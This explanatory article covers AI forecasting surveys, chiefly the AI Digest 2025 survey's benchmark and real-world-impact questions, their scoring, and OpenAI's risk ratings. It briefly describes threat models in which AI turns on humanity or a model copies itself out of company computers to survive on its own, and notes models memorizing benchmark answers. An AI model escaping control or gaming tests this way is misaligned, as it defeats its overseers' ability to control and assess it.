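# Forecasting surveys on AI R&amp;D progress and real-world AI impacts

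## How a forecasting survey about AI works

A forecasting survey is a questionnaire in which people predict what will happen by specific dates, so that anyone can later check their answers against events. Answers to an ordinary opinion poll about AI can't be checked this way. For example, no event will settle whether people were right to expect AI to do them good over the next twenty years. Several groups now run forecasting surveys about AI, and many ask the same people to predict both AI systems' benchmark scores and AI's effects on the wider world. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that let researchers compare systems over time. The questions about wider effects cover things like company revenues, the danger of cyberattacks and public worry.

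### One question, taken apart

AI Digest is a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI. On the front page of its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, its staff invited readers to "pre-register" their expectations for 2025, meaning to record them before anybody knew the outcome. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the questions in full. One question was what the publicly reported annualized revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three companies that build large AI models, would add up to by December 31, 2025, in billions of dollars.

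Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a growing company, it is well above actual revenue for the year. Suppose monthly revenue starts at $1.0 billion in January and rises by $0.1 billion a month, reaching $2.1 billion in December. The year's total is $18.6 billion, but the annualized figure for December is $25.2 billion. A respondent who overlooks the word "annualized" will forecast the smaller yearly total instead.

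The organizers picked these three because they were the most valuable companies that sold only AI. Google and Microsoft are far bigger, but it is hard to say how much of an Office subscription counts as AI revenue. The organizers accepted that a fourth company could boom without affecting the answer. Even with only these three companies, the sum mixes accounting methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the cut it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price.

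Alongside the question, respondents saw the latest figures the organizers had found: $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic by the end of that year, and $100 million for xAI in November, for a total of $4.7 billion. Such figures save respondents time searching, but they also draw answers toward them, an effect known as anchoring, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the standing weaknesses of expert surveys. An outdated figure can therefore skew forecasts, and OpenAI's was already three months old when the survey opened, in a fast-growing business. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with LEAP, the monthly survey they describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They told respondents that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of an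 economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

Someone must eventually decide the true answer to each question. Forecasters call this decision the resolution, and the rules for it should be set before anyone answers. The revenue question relied on public reporting, so the organizers had to choose among reports. Then xAI bought the social network X, which brought in revenue unrelated to AI models. Binksmith and colleagues announced that they would estimate xAI's AI-related revenue instead. This was a sensible fix, but they made it after everyone had answered, and it replaced the reported number specified in the question with an estimate.

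Some questions cannot be resolved as written. The same survey asked how OpenAI would rate its own models' powers of persuasion, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so the organizers declared the question ambiguous. LEAP's organizers try to plan for such problems in advance. Their question on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, is resolved by the score that Epoch AI reports. If no credible report exists, the organizers decide with the help of at least three outside experts. If someone has changed the problems, they commission a new test on the original set, and if a model has seen the problems in training, they may adjust or throw out its score. Even with this much care, Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

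The survey's rules also determine which results count. *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, on the prediction market site Manifold, reproduces the rules for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. An AI system may make many attempts and keep the best, because the human engineers it competes with could also see their scores as they worked. It may not use more computing power than those engineers' wages would buy. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, the organizers did not allow the best of several attempts to count, because a programmer at work has no answer key for choosing among them.

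Some quantities have no source that could settle a forecast. "Progress in AI" is one example, because no benchmark may fairly measure two models of very different ability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, instead used an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. This gives respondents something definite to estimate, but their answers can't be checked because the panel doesn't exist.

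### Combining and scoring the answers

Forecasting surveys are usually summarized by the median forecast. Each respondent gives a central estimate, a value they think the true outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and the organizers take the middle one. If five people answer 10, 15, 20, 25 and 180, the median is 20, while the average is 50 because of the one very high answer. LEAP does use averages when respondents split 100% among several scenarios, since the medians for the separate scenarios may not add up to 100%.

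Combining answers usually makes a forecast more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI experts, cites the well-established finding that a pooled prediction can be much better than a randomly chosen person's. Pooling cancels errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove an error that everybody shares, such as one caused by a misleading baseline.

A median of medians also hides why people are unsure. Two respondents who are certain of 10 and of 50 have the same midpoint as two who both answer 30 and admit they have little idea. Murphy and colleagues therefore fit a probability distribution to each person's answers, mix the distributions together and split the total variance into two parts:

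total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The first term is doubt within people's heads and the second is disagreement between them.

Each forecast gets a score once the outcome is known. The standard score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table shows the score she should expect for each of four probabilities she could report.

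| Reported probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty, given her 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she actually believes. If she believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and she controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. A scoring rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy is called proper. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance from the truth without the squaring, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

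Numerical forecasts need a different scoring rule. LEAP respondents typically give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. For the 25th, the rule penalizes each unit of overestimate three times as much as a unit of underestimate, so respondents do best by naming the value they think has a 25% chance of being too high. For the 75th, the penalties are reversed, and for the median they are equal.

Even with a proper scoring rule, a prize that goes only to the winner encourages forecasters to take extreme positions, because they gain more from coming first than from doing well on average. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They pay experts up to $2,000 a year for taking part and add prizes for accuracy. AI Digest offered a place on a leaderboard, which creates a weaker form of the same incentive.

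Surveys may also ask for an 80% interval, a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 such intervals contain it. If only 55 do, the ranges are too narrow and the forecasters are overconfident; if 98 do, the ranges are too wide. Besides being well calibrated, forecasts need to be narrow enough to be useful, since a forecast that a benchmark score will fall between 0% and 100% is always correct but gives no information.

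Measuring calibration also takes many questions. Suppose one forecaster's "70%" events happen 70% of the time and another's happen 60% of the time. Telling the two apart by the usual threshold of two standard errors takes roughly ninety independent questions, and AI Digest's survey had eleven. Having hundreds of respondents helps less than one might expect, because they all forecast the same eleven outcomes, and a single surprise can fall outside nearly everyone's interval.

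### Who answers

AI Digest recruited 421 respondents through an open call on its Twitter account, its mailing list and its staff's own networks. Respondents recruited this way don't represent any larger population, but their forecasts can still be informative, particularly if the organizers collect enough background to compare groups, such as people who do and don't expect human-level AI soon. Because every question was optional, each median comes from a slightly different set of respondents. Epoch AI counted 380 people who answered on RE-Bench and 317 who answered on revenue.

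LEAP is an invited panel. Its organizers listed prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers and wrote to them, so they could compare those who responded with everyone invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. The organizers weighted the answers, counting some more and others less, to make the panel resemble the list, which brought the two shares to 12% and 16%. Weighting can correct only for characteristics the organizers measured, so it would not help if people declined because they found the survey silly.

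Most earlier surveys sampled published researchers, usually people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. This population is large and clearly defined, but it leaves out economists and those company engineers who do not publish. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't guarantee an ability to predict its progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* raises this doubt about its own respondents, noting that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It adds that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, so AI experts may have similar trends on which to base their forecasts. Low response rates are a separate problem, and Pew Research Center (2025) states that its expert results represent only the experts who responded.

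Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of those on the LEAP panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They are on the panel for their forecasting skill rather than to represent the opinion of a profession. Researchers can use the surveys to test whether skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI.

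Any of these groups can be surveyed once or repeatedly. When two one-off surveys give different medians, the reason may be that different people answered. Surveying the same panel again removes that explanation, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that it may also help separate real changes of mind from noise.

### Why ask about benchmarks and effects together

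About half of AI Digest's 2025 survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned effects in the world. Epoch AI explains this pairing with a view of the future in which AI systems take over the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, so capabilities surge and large risks follow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view, a scenario with dates that others can check against events. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year, during an arms race between the United States and China and with a danger that AI turns on humanity. Its authors mostly expected events to move more slowly than the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander put Kokotajlo's median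 for the surge at 2028 and the other authors' medians later.

The argument depends on what Eli Lifland, one of the authors, described to Lawfare as a "superhuman coder", an AI as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. A company that had one could do its research faster and build its next model sooner, and that model would do even more of the research. Serious harm from AI-assisted attacks, or from people losing control of the systems, might then come with little warning. If that is right, scores on coding and research tasks are early signs of the real-world effects that matter. A survey would then need to cover both, because questions about effects alone might detect the change too late, and questions about benchmarks alone could not show whether high scores lead to real-world effects.

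Many people doubt that benchmarks are a good measure of progress toward human-level AI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and Epoch AI attributes much of his disagreement with Lifland to how far each trusts benchmarks. RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Asking the same people to forecast both benchmark scores and real-world impacts can help test how closely the two are linked. LEAP also did this. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round that asked about a hard programming benchmark as well as junior hiring, company valuations and data centers. Lifland and Romeo Dean co-wrote both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey, and the survey's questions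 reflect what they think matters.

Three more quantities recur in these surveys, and all are easy to misread. The first is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours. Its 80% time horizon will be shorter, because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks. The usual figures come from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and cover software tasks. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, but acknowledges that it has flaws.

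Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it, and it depends on which work is measured. Say coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI doubles the speed of coding. A project that took 100 days now takes 80, so an uplift of 2 in coding is an uplift of only 1.25 in research. METR (2026) also distinguishes the speed of the work from its value to the worker's team or leadership. People who use AI to get quickly through tasks they would otherwise have skipped may gain a lot of speed but add little value.

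High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is roughly AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Published definitions differ on whether "every task" includes physical work. AI Digest's question specified every *cognitive* task. Epoch AI, writing about the same survey, quotes a definition without that word and takes it to include robotics. The definition in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers cognitive tasks but does not mention cost. Someone who expects robots to be able to do plumbing ten years after AI can do all cognitive tasks could give dates a decade apart, depending on which definition they read.

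## The AI 2025 survey: forecasts of AI research benchmarks

AI Digest ran its 2025 survey with Dean and Lifland of AI Futures Project. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, while people in the field were debating whether scaling up AI models had stopped producing improvements. Binksmith and colleagues wanted to record predictions for what they thought might be a pivotal year. In five of the eleven questions, respondents forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The median forecast was fairly close on most of these five, though some of that accuracy depended on when people answered and what the organizers counted.

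The 421 respondents knew more about AI than the general public, but only about one in seven had more than five years of experience in the field. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, and 90% thought it would arrive by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Several well-known AI forecasters shared their answers publicly, and Binksmith and colleagues think some of those forecasters' followers then took the survey. So the results mostly show how well one community with unusually strong views about AI could forecast a year ahead.

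Lifland, who also contributed to *AI 2027*, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. He therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, though AI Futures Project reports that three of his colleagues competed under their own names and that one of them, Jonas Vollmer, came tenth out of 413. The arrangement is awkward because Lifland was judging how fast AI had progressed, a subject on which he had published views. There is fairly little room for bias on the benchmark questions, because most of the answers come from published scores. The organizers' judgment calls moved results in both directions. They rejected one high score because it came from repeated attempts, and they raised another result after first publishing a lower one.

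### What the five benchmarks test

METR built RE-Bench to measure how far AI systems can automate AI research. Each of its seven tasks starts from working code that the AI system has to improve. Two tasks are scored on how fast a program runs, three on a model's prediction error, and two on a win rate.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. Professional developers screened the problems to remove faulty ones. The AI system gets the project's code and a description of the problem, then edits the code to fix it. The fix counts as successful if the automated tests that failed because of the problem now pass and those that already passed still do.

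*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking with 40 puzzles from professional-level "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into a deliberately weak system to find secret text. In one puzzle, the target is a website that asks for a one-time password. A file contains the username and ordinary password, both "admin", and a programming mistake lets an attacker skip the one-time password. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours per puzzle. When the benchmark came out, models working without hints had solved only puzzles that took those teams 11 minutes or less. AI Digest's question also counted only runs without hints.

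*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday computer use with 369 tasks on a real desktop computer that has a browser, an email program, spreadsheets and other software. After each attempt, a script inspects the machine to check whether the task is done. Computer science students completed 72.36% of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each, while the best model initially completed 12.24%. Most tasks are short. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that only 12% take more than 20 steps. One of the longer tasks, marking a class's multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104 steps.

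FrontierMath's problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number, matrix or other object that a computer can check, and the problem writers aimed to keep the chance of guessing it below 1%.

Epoch AI considers the link to AI research clear for the first three benchmarks, which involve a lot of coding, and debatable for the other two. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general ability. The forecasts were also correlated. Someone who guessed the overall pace of progress correctly would do well on most of the five questions, so they give less evidence of forecasting skill than five independent questions would.

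### The forecasts and the outcomes

| Benchmark | Attempts allowed | Score respondents started from | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Many, keeping the best | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | One | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Up to ten | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | One | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | One | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecast basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, with Cybench the one exception. When it wrote this, the OSWorld result stood at 66.3%. That result later changed to 72.6%, which increased the miss from about 6 percentage points to nearly 13, more than the 7-point miss on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasters expected fast progress but were, on balance, slightly too cautious, as the final score was higher than the median forecast on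 four of the five benchmarks, though only barely on two of them.

Percentage points can also make a miss near the top of a scale look smaller than it is. The median forecast for SWE-bench implied that the best system would fail on 12% of the problems. The best system failed on 19%, a difference of 7 percentage points but over 50% more failures than forecast.

An individual forecaster's results could differ from the crowd's. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third on the leaderboard, reviewed her own answers and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

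### How RE-Bench scores work

The seven RE-Bench tasks have different natural units, such as seconds or win rates, so METR converts each result to a common scale before averaging. On that scale 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a reference solution written by an expert. For a task about speed, a straight-line version of the conversion would be:

score = (starting time − new time) / (starting time − reference time)

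If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the expert's version takes 40, an AI system that gets the time down to 70 seconds scores 0.5. A system that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches 20 seconds scores 1.33. A score above 1 means the system beat the expert's reference solution.

METR had also given the tasks to skilled human engineers. With eight hours per task, the median engineer scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The best AI result at the end of 2024 was 0.61, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved by taking the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task. This roughly matched the median engineer's score at a similar cost, about $1,300 compared with $1,500. The highest human score that respondents saw was 1.27, for the best of eight engineers' attempts. A forecast of 1.1 therefore meant that AI would close about three-quarters of the gap between 0.61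 and 1.27 in one year.

Some respondents' forecasts were much higher. The survey page listed an estimated ceiling for each of the seven tasks, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53 and averaging 1.82. Some forecasts exceeded that average, and Epoch AI suspects from the written explanations that these respondents overlooked the ceiling rather than disagreed with it. The organizers presented the ceilings as estimates of what a person could reach in a week, and guessed that the limit with unlimited time was around 2.0, so Epoch AI slightly overstates the case when it calls 1.82 a theoretical maximum. A forecast of 1.9 was very bold but not impossible. A forecast well above 2 would have needed an argument that the estimates were wrong.

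The close match between 1.1 and 1.13 is also less solid than it looks. The outcome is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks that the question specified. Leaving out two tasks can change the average considerably. The maximum possible average falls to 1.54 without the two tasks with the highest maximum scores, and rises to 2.03 without the two with the lowest. The outcome also excludes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two strong models from late 2025. Either might have scored higher, in which case the median forecast would have been too low.

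### The o3 announcement

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The organizers recorded the result as 24%, their best guess at o3's score if running it cost no more than paying human mathematicians.

This split the respondents on the leaderboard into 138 people who forecast without knowing about o3 and 275 who could have known about it. Epoch AI puts the earlier group's median forecast for FrontierMath about 30 points below the final 40.7%, and the later group's about 10 points above it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The earlier group's forecast was for the end of 2025, but it was out of date before 2024 ended.

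The overall median of 40% was thus accurate partly because it combined forecasts from one group that were far too low with forecasts from another that were somewhat too high. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have looked badly wrong. If nearly everyone in the earlier group answered below 40%, and the two groups made up the same shares of respondents to this question as they did on the leaderboard, only about a quarter of the later group can have answered below 40%.

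Different people answered before and after the announcement, and they weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison wasn't a clean experiment. People who join a survey just after a big AI announcement may already be more excited about AI. The organizers also updated the reference scores on the survey page some weeks after launch, so later respondents saw different scores. Still, a jump of around 40 points is hard to explain without o3.

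Prediction markets on the same question reacted similarly. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* originally offered narrow ranges at the low end, such as 2–5% and 5–10%, but put everything from 30% to 100% into a single answer. Traders eventually gave that answer an 89% chance, which made the market nearly useless, and Manifold opened a second one with narrower ranges at the high end.

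Epoch AI thinks people, including its own analyst, slightly overreacted to o3. In May 2025 he expected the year's best FrontierMath score to end up clearly above 50%, and in retrospect he thinks even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that solved all of those would score about 75%. But the levels didn't reliably predict which problems are hard for AI, partly because a model can sometimes reach the right answer to a difficult problem through an informal argument, without doing the full mathematics.

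News about one model affected the other questions too. Binksmith and colleagues found that RE-Bench forecasts were generally higher after the announcement. In February 2025, small groups of 8 to 15 people were answering the same questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where AI Digest had also posted them. Their medians were higher than the survey's on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Survey median | Metaculus median, February 2025 | Outcome |
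|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |

The extra optimism made the forecasts more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld and less accurate on the other three. These groups are too small to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if o3 made people more optimistic about AI in general.

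Later respondents had an advantage overall. The ranks that AI Futures Project gives for its staff show that people who forecast after o3 was announced took 14 of the top 16 places on the leaderboard, which covers all the survey's questions. They made up two-thirds of the entrants, so a proportional share would have been about 11 places. Cotra, one of the two exceptions, answered on December 13, about a week before the announcement.

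### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

Only a few dozen respondents explained their answers, so any account of their reasoning is partly guesswork. Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some respondents mentioned how hard the tasks were but didn't extend the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a high score would suggest that a model could carry out real attacks and would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

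The second argument turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable, because an unpublished score could not count and the outcome therefore depended partly on what companies published. The 82% comes from Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model solved 32 of 39 tasks. Anthropic had set up only 39 of the original 40 tasks, but the missing one hardly matters, since the score on all 40 would have been 80% or 82.5%.

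A third possible reason is the starting score. The survey page gave the best result so far as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% when it tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with its UK counterpart, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Binksmith and colleagues say they did not know about this result while the survey was running.

The median respondent forecast a rise of 27 points, from the outdated baseline of 35% in the survey materials to 62%. The same rise from the correct baseline of 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. A respondent who instead expected the score to grow by a factor of 1.77 would have reached 80%, which is nearly right. Multiplying makes less sense as a score approaches 100%, so the smaller correction is more believable. The outdated baseline could therefore well explain half of the survey's worst benchmark miss,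 and that half would not reflect how well respondents understood AI.

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and their reasons were better. Some argued that models like o3 are especially good at this kind of coding problem. Some pointed out that AI companies try hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, which Anthropic often lists first when it announces a model. Others argued that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Scores were already around 72%, on the steep part of the curve, so they expected them to reach about 90% within the year.

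That 72% was the wrong starting point, because the question allowed only one attempt and Binksmith and colleagues describe the 71.7% OpenAI reported for o3 as the best of five. The best score that counted in December was 62%. Some other respondents still started from the 55% that the page first showed. Respondents who agreed about the speed of progress could therefore have given quite different forecasts, depending on which of the three numbers they started from.

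*AI 2027* contained an overshoot on the same benchmark, as AI Futures Project's staff acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped at 80.9%. It doubted that faulty problems made higher scores impossible, because separate analyses had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were faulty. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one of the models it had tested.

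*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. Multiplying the two figures gives about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the earlier estimates. A model that fixed every bug correctly but couldn't know what the faulty tests required might therefore score around 84%, just above the 2025 result.

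*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A panel of automated judges checked the 500 problems for tests that require more than the problem description specifies. The panel flagged 23% of the problems but rated two-thirds of those cases as mild.

Faulty tests can't be the only problem, because scores later rose far above 84%. Models may sometimes pass an unreasonable test by luck, but they may also have memorized the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the problems that models had probably seen in training and recalculated the scores of the ten best systems. Overall scores fell by up to 11.8%. On problems that would take a programmer one to four hours, every system's score fell by more than 20%.

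Under the survey question's rules, as reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, the organizers would adjust or disqualify scores if there was evidence that contaminated training data had raised them substantially. They resolved the question at 80.9%, the best published score, before most such evidence appeared. A corrected figure would probably have been lower, making the forecasters' overestimate larger.

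### Benchmarks that changed during the year

The OSWorld benchmark changed in July 2025, although people who forecast a benchmark score usually assume that the test will stay the same. Its makers, XLANG Lab, released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified after addressing more than 300 problems, including changed websites and unclear instructions. According to Epoch AI, the revision altered most of the tasks, further edits changed another 10% of the instructions, and about 10% of the tasks use live information from the web.

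In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a trader compared two systems' scores on the original and revised versions of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26% to 28% on the original to nearly 36% on the revised version, while the score of OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from as much as 36% to about 31%. No single correction could therefore convert new scores into old ones.

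Lifland wrote in the same discussion that the question should resolve based on the original version, "as best we can estimate". He planned to ask the benchmark's makers for a score and, if that failed, to make his own estimate or cancel the question. By the end of the year, traders were treating results on the revised version as valid, and the organizers settled on 72.6%. This is almost the same as the students' 72.36%, but the students had worked on the original tasks, so the two numbers are not enough to conclude that AI had caught up with people at using a computer.

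What counted as an AI system also caused some confusion. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site separates general models from "agentic frameworks", which combine one or more models in a structured workflow. For example, one model might plan while another finds the right place to click. The survey's rules allowed both categories. One trader had missed this, and another had not noticed that the site's default view showed only some of the results. The same oversight may explain why the organizers first published 66.3%.

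Frameworks like these make the single-attempt rule harder to apply, because a system can try several courses of action internally and submit only one. Traders argued that this was still a single attempt, since the system had to choose without being told which answer was correct, much as a person might think through a few options first. That seems right under the rules as written, but it means a "one attempt" score can depend heavily on how much computing power the developer uses for that attempt.

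FrontierMath had the same issue, because its scores depend on who runs the test. Respondents saw a score of 24% for o3 from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's best result for the same model was 18.7%. The final score of 40.7% also came from Epoch AI. Someone who expected the score to double during 2025 would have forecast 48% from OpenAI's result and 37% from Epoch AI's. The change of tester may therefore explain part of the later group's overestimate of about 10 points.

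OpenAI later reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, using its own software tools. On Manifold's second FrontierMath market, one trader objected that this was more than double the score Epoch AI had measured and called comparing the two meaningless. Another replied that the question was about the best AI system and that a developer's extra tools are part of its system. Both had a point, because developers' scores come closer to showing what AI can do with every advantage, while scores from a single independent tester are better for measuring change over time. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI held back. That was another reason to prefer the independent score, but the organizers would have helped respondents by saying in advance which score they would use.

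### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

Several of these tests have since become too easy for AI systems. By September 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Vals.ai, a site that ranks models, had archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it in February and recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. But SWE-bench Pro has problems too, since the same judges flagged 35% of its public tasks, compared with 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

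AI World (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task on the first attempt. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing working attacks, but early comparisons made the two models look more alike than they were because several of the tests were close to saturated.

XLANG Lab has replaced OSWorld with OSWorld 2.0, a far harder version with 108 tasks. According to Epoch AI, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks.

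## The AI 2025 survey: forecasts of risk ratings, revenue and public concern

The other six questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey concerned AI's effects on the world. Four were about dangerous capabilities, one was about AI companies' revenues and one was about public concern. These forecasts were generally less accurate than the benchmark forecasts. The median forecast for revenue was about half the true figure, and the median for public concern was about three times the true figure. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that the risk from biological and similar weapons would rise, which Epoch AI lists as having happened.

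### Turning fears into ratings

For each of four risk areas, the survey asked whether OpenAI would report a higher rating by the end of 2025 than it had given o1-preview, a model from 2024. The areas were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had committed the company to publishing ratings of its models in each area as low, medium, high or critical. The survey used these ratings because people would disagree at the end of the year about whether AI had made cyberattacks worse or brought people closer to losing control of it.

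| Area | o1-preview's rating | What the next level required | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium: makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example twice as fast | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium: carries out varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a small project | 65% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High: helps an expert develop a new kind of threat, or enables anyone with basic training to create a threat | 30% | Yes |
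| Persuasion | Medium | High: is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | 40% | Void |

The survey asked about lower levels of risk than the names of the areas suggest. For model autonomy, it asked about the medium level, which a model could reach by doing routine programming. Loss of control belongs at the critical level, two steps higher, where a model could copy itself out of the company's computers, survive on its own or do AI research without people.

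The CBRN risk levels depend mainly on who a model can help. At the low level, a model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine. At the medium level, it helps experts create a known threat. At the high level, it enables people with as little training as an introductory university biology course to create one, and at the critical level, people need no training. The high and critical levels also cover helping experts develop new threats.

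The questions used "pre-mitigation" ratings, which describe a model before OpenAI adds safeguards. For these ratings, testers look for the worst the model can do, and may train a special version of it for the misuse they are testing. A second rating describes the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI promised not to release a model if this second rating was above medium, and not to develop it further if the rating was critical.

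A rating is therefore a company's judgment of what its model could do, not a measure of actual harm. A model could be rated high for years without hurting anyone if its safeguards worked. Criminals could also do serious damage with a low-rated model, or with another company's, without changing OpenAI's ratings. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* mentions that Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections because of the model's improved CBRN capabilities, but this could not affect the answer to a question about OpenAI.

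OpenAI has a stake in the risk ratings it gives its own models. Under its 2023 rules, an OpenAI team ran the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, and the company's leadership made the final decision, which the board could reverse. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative. Respondents had to forecast both what the models would be able to do and how OpenAI would rate them.

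### Cybersecurity and autonomy

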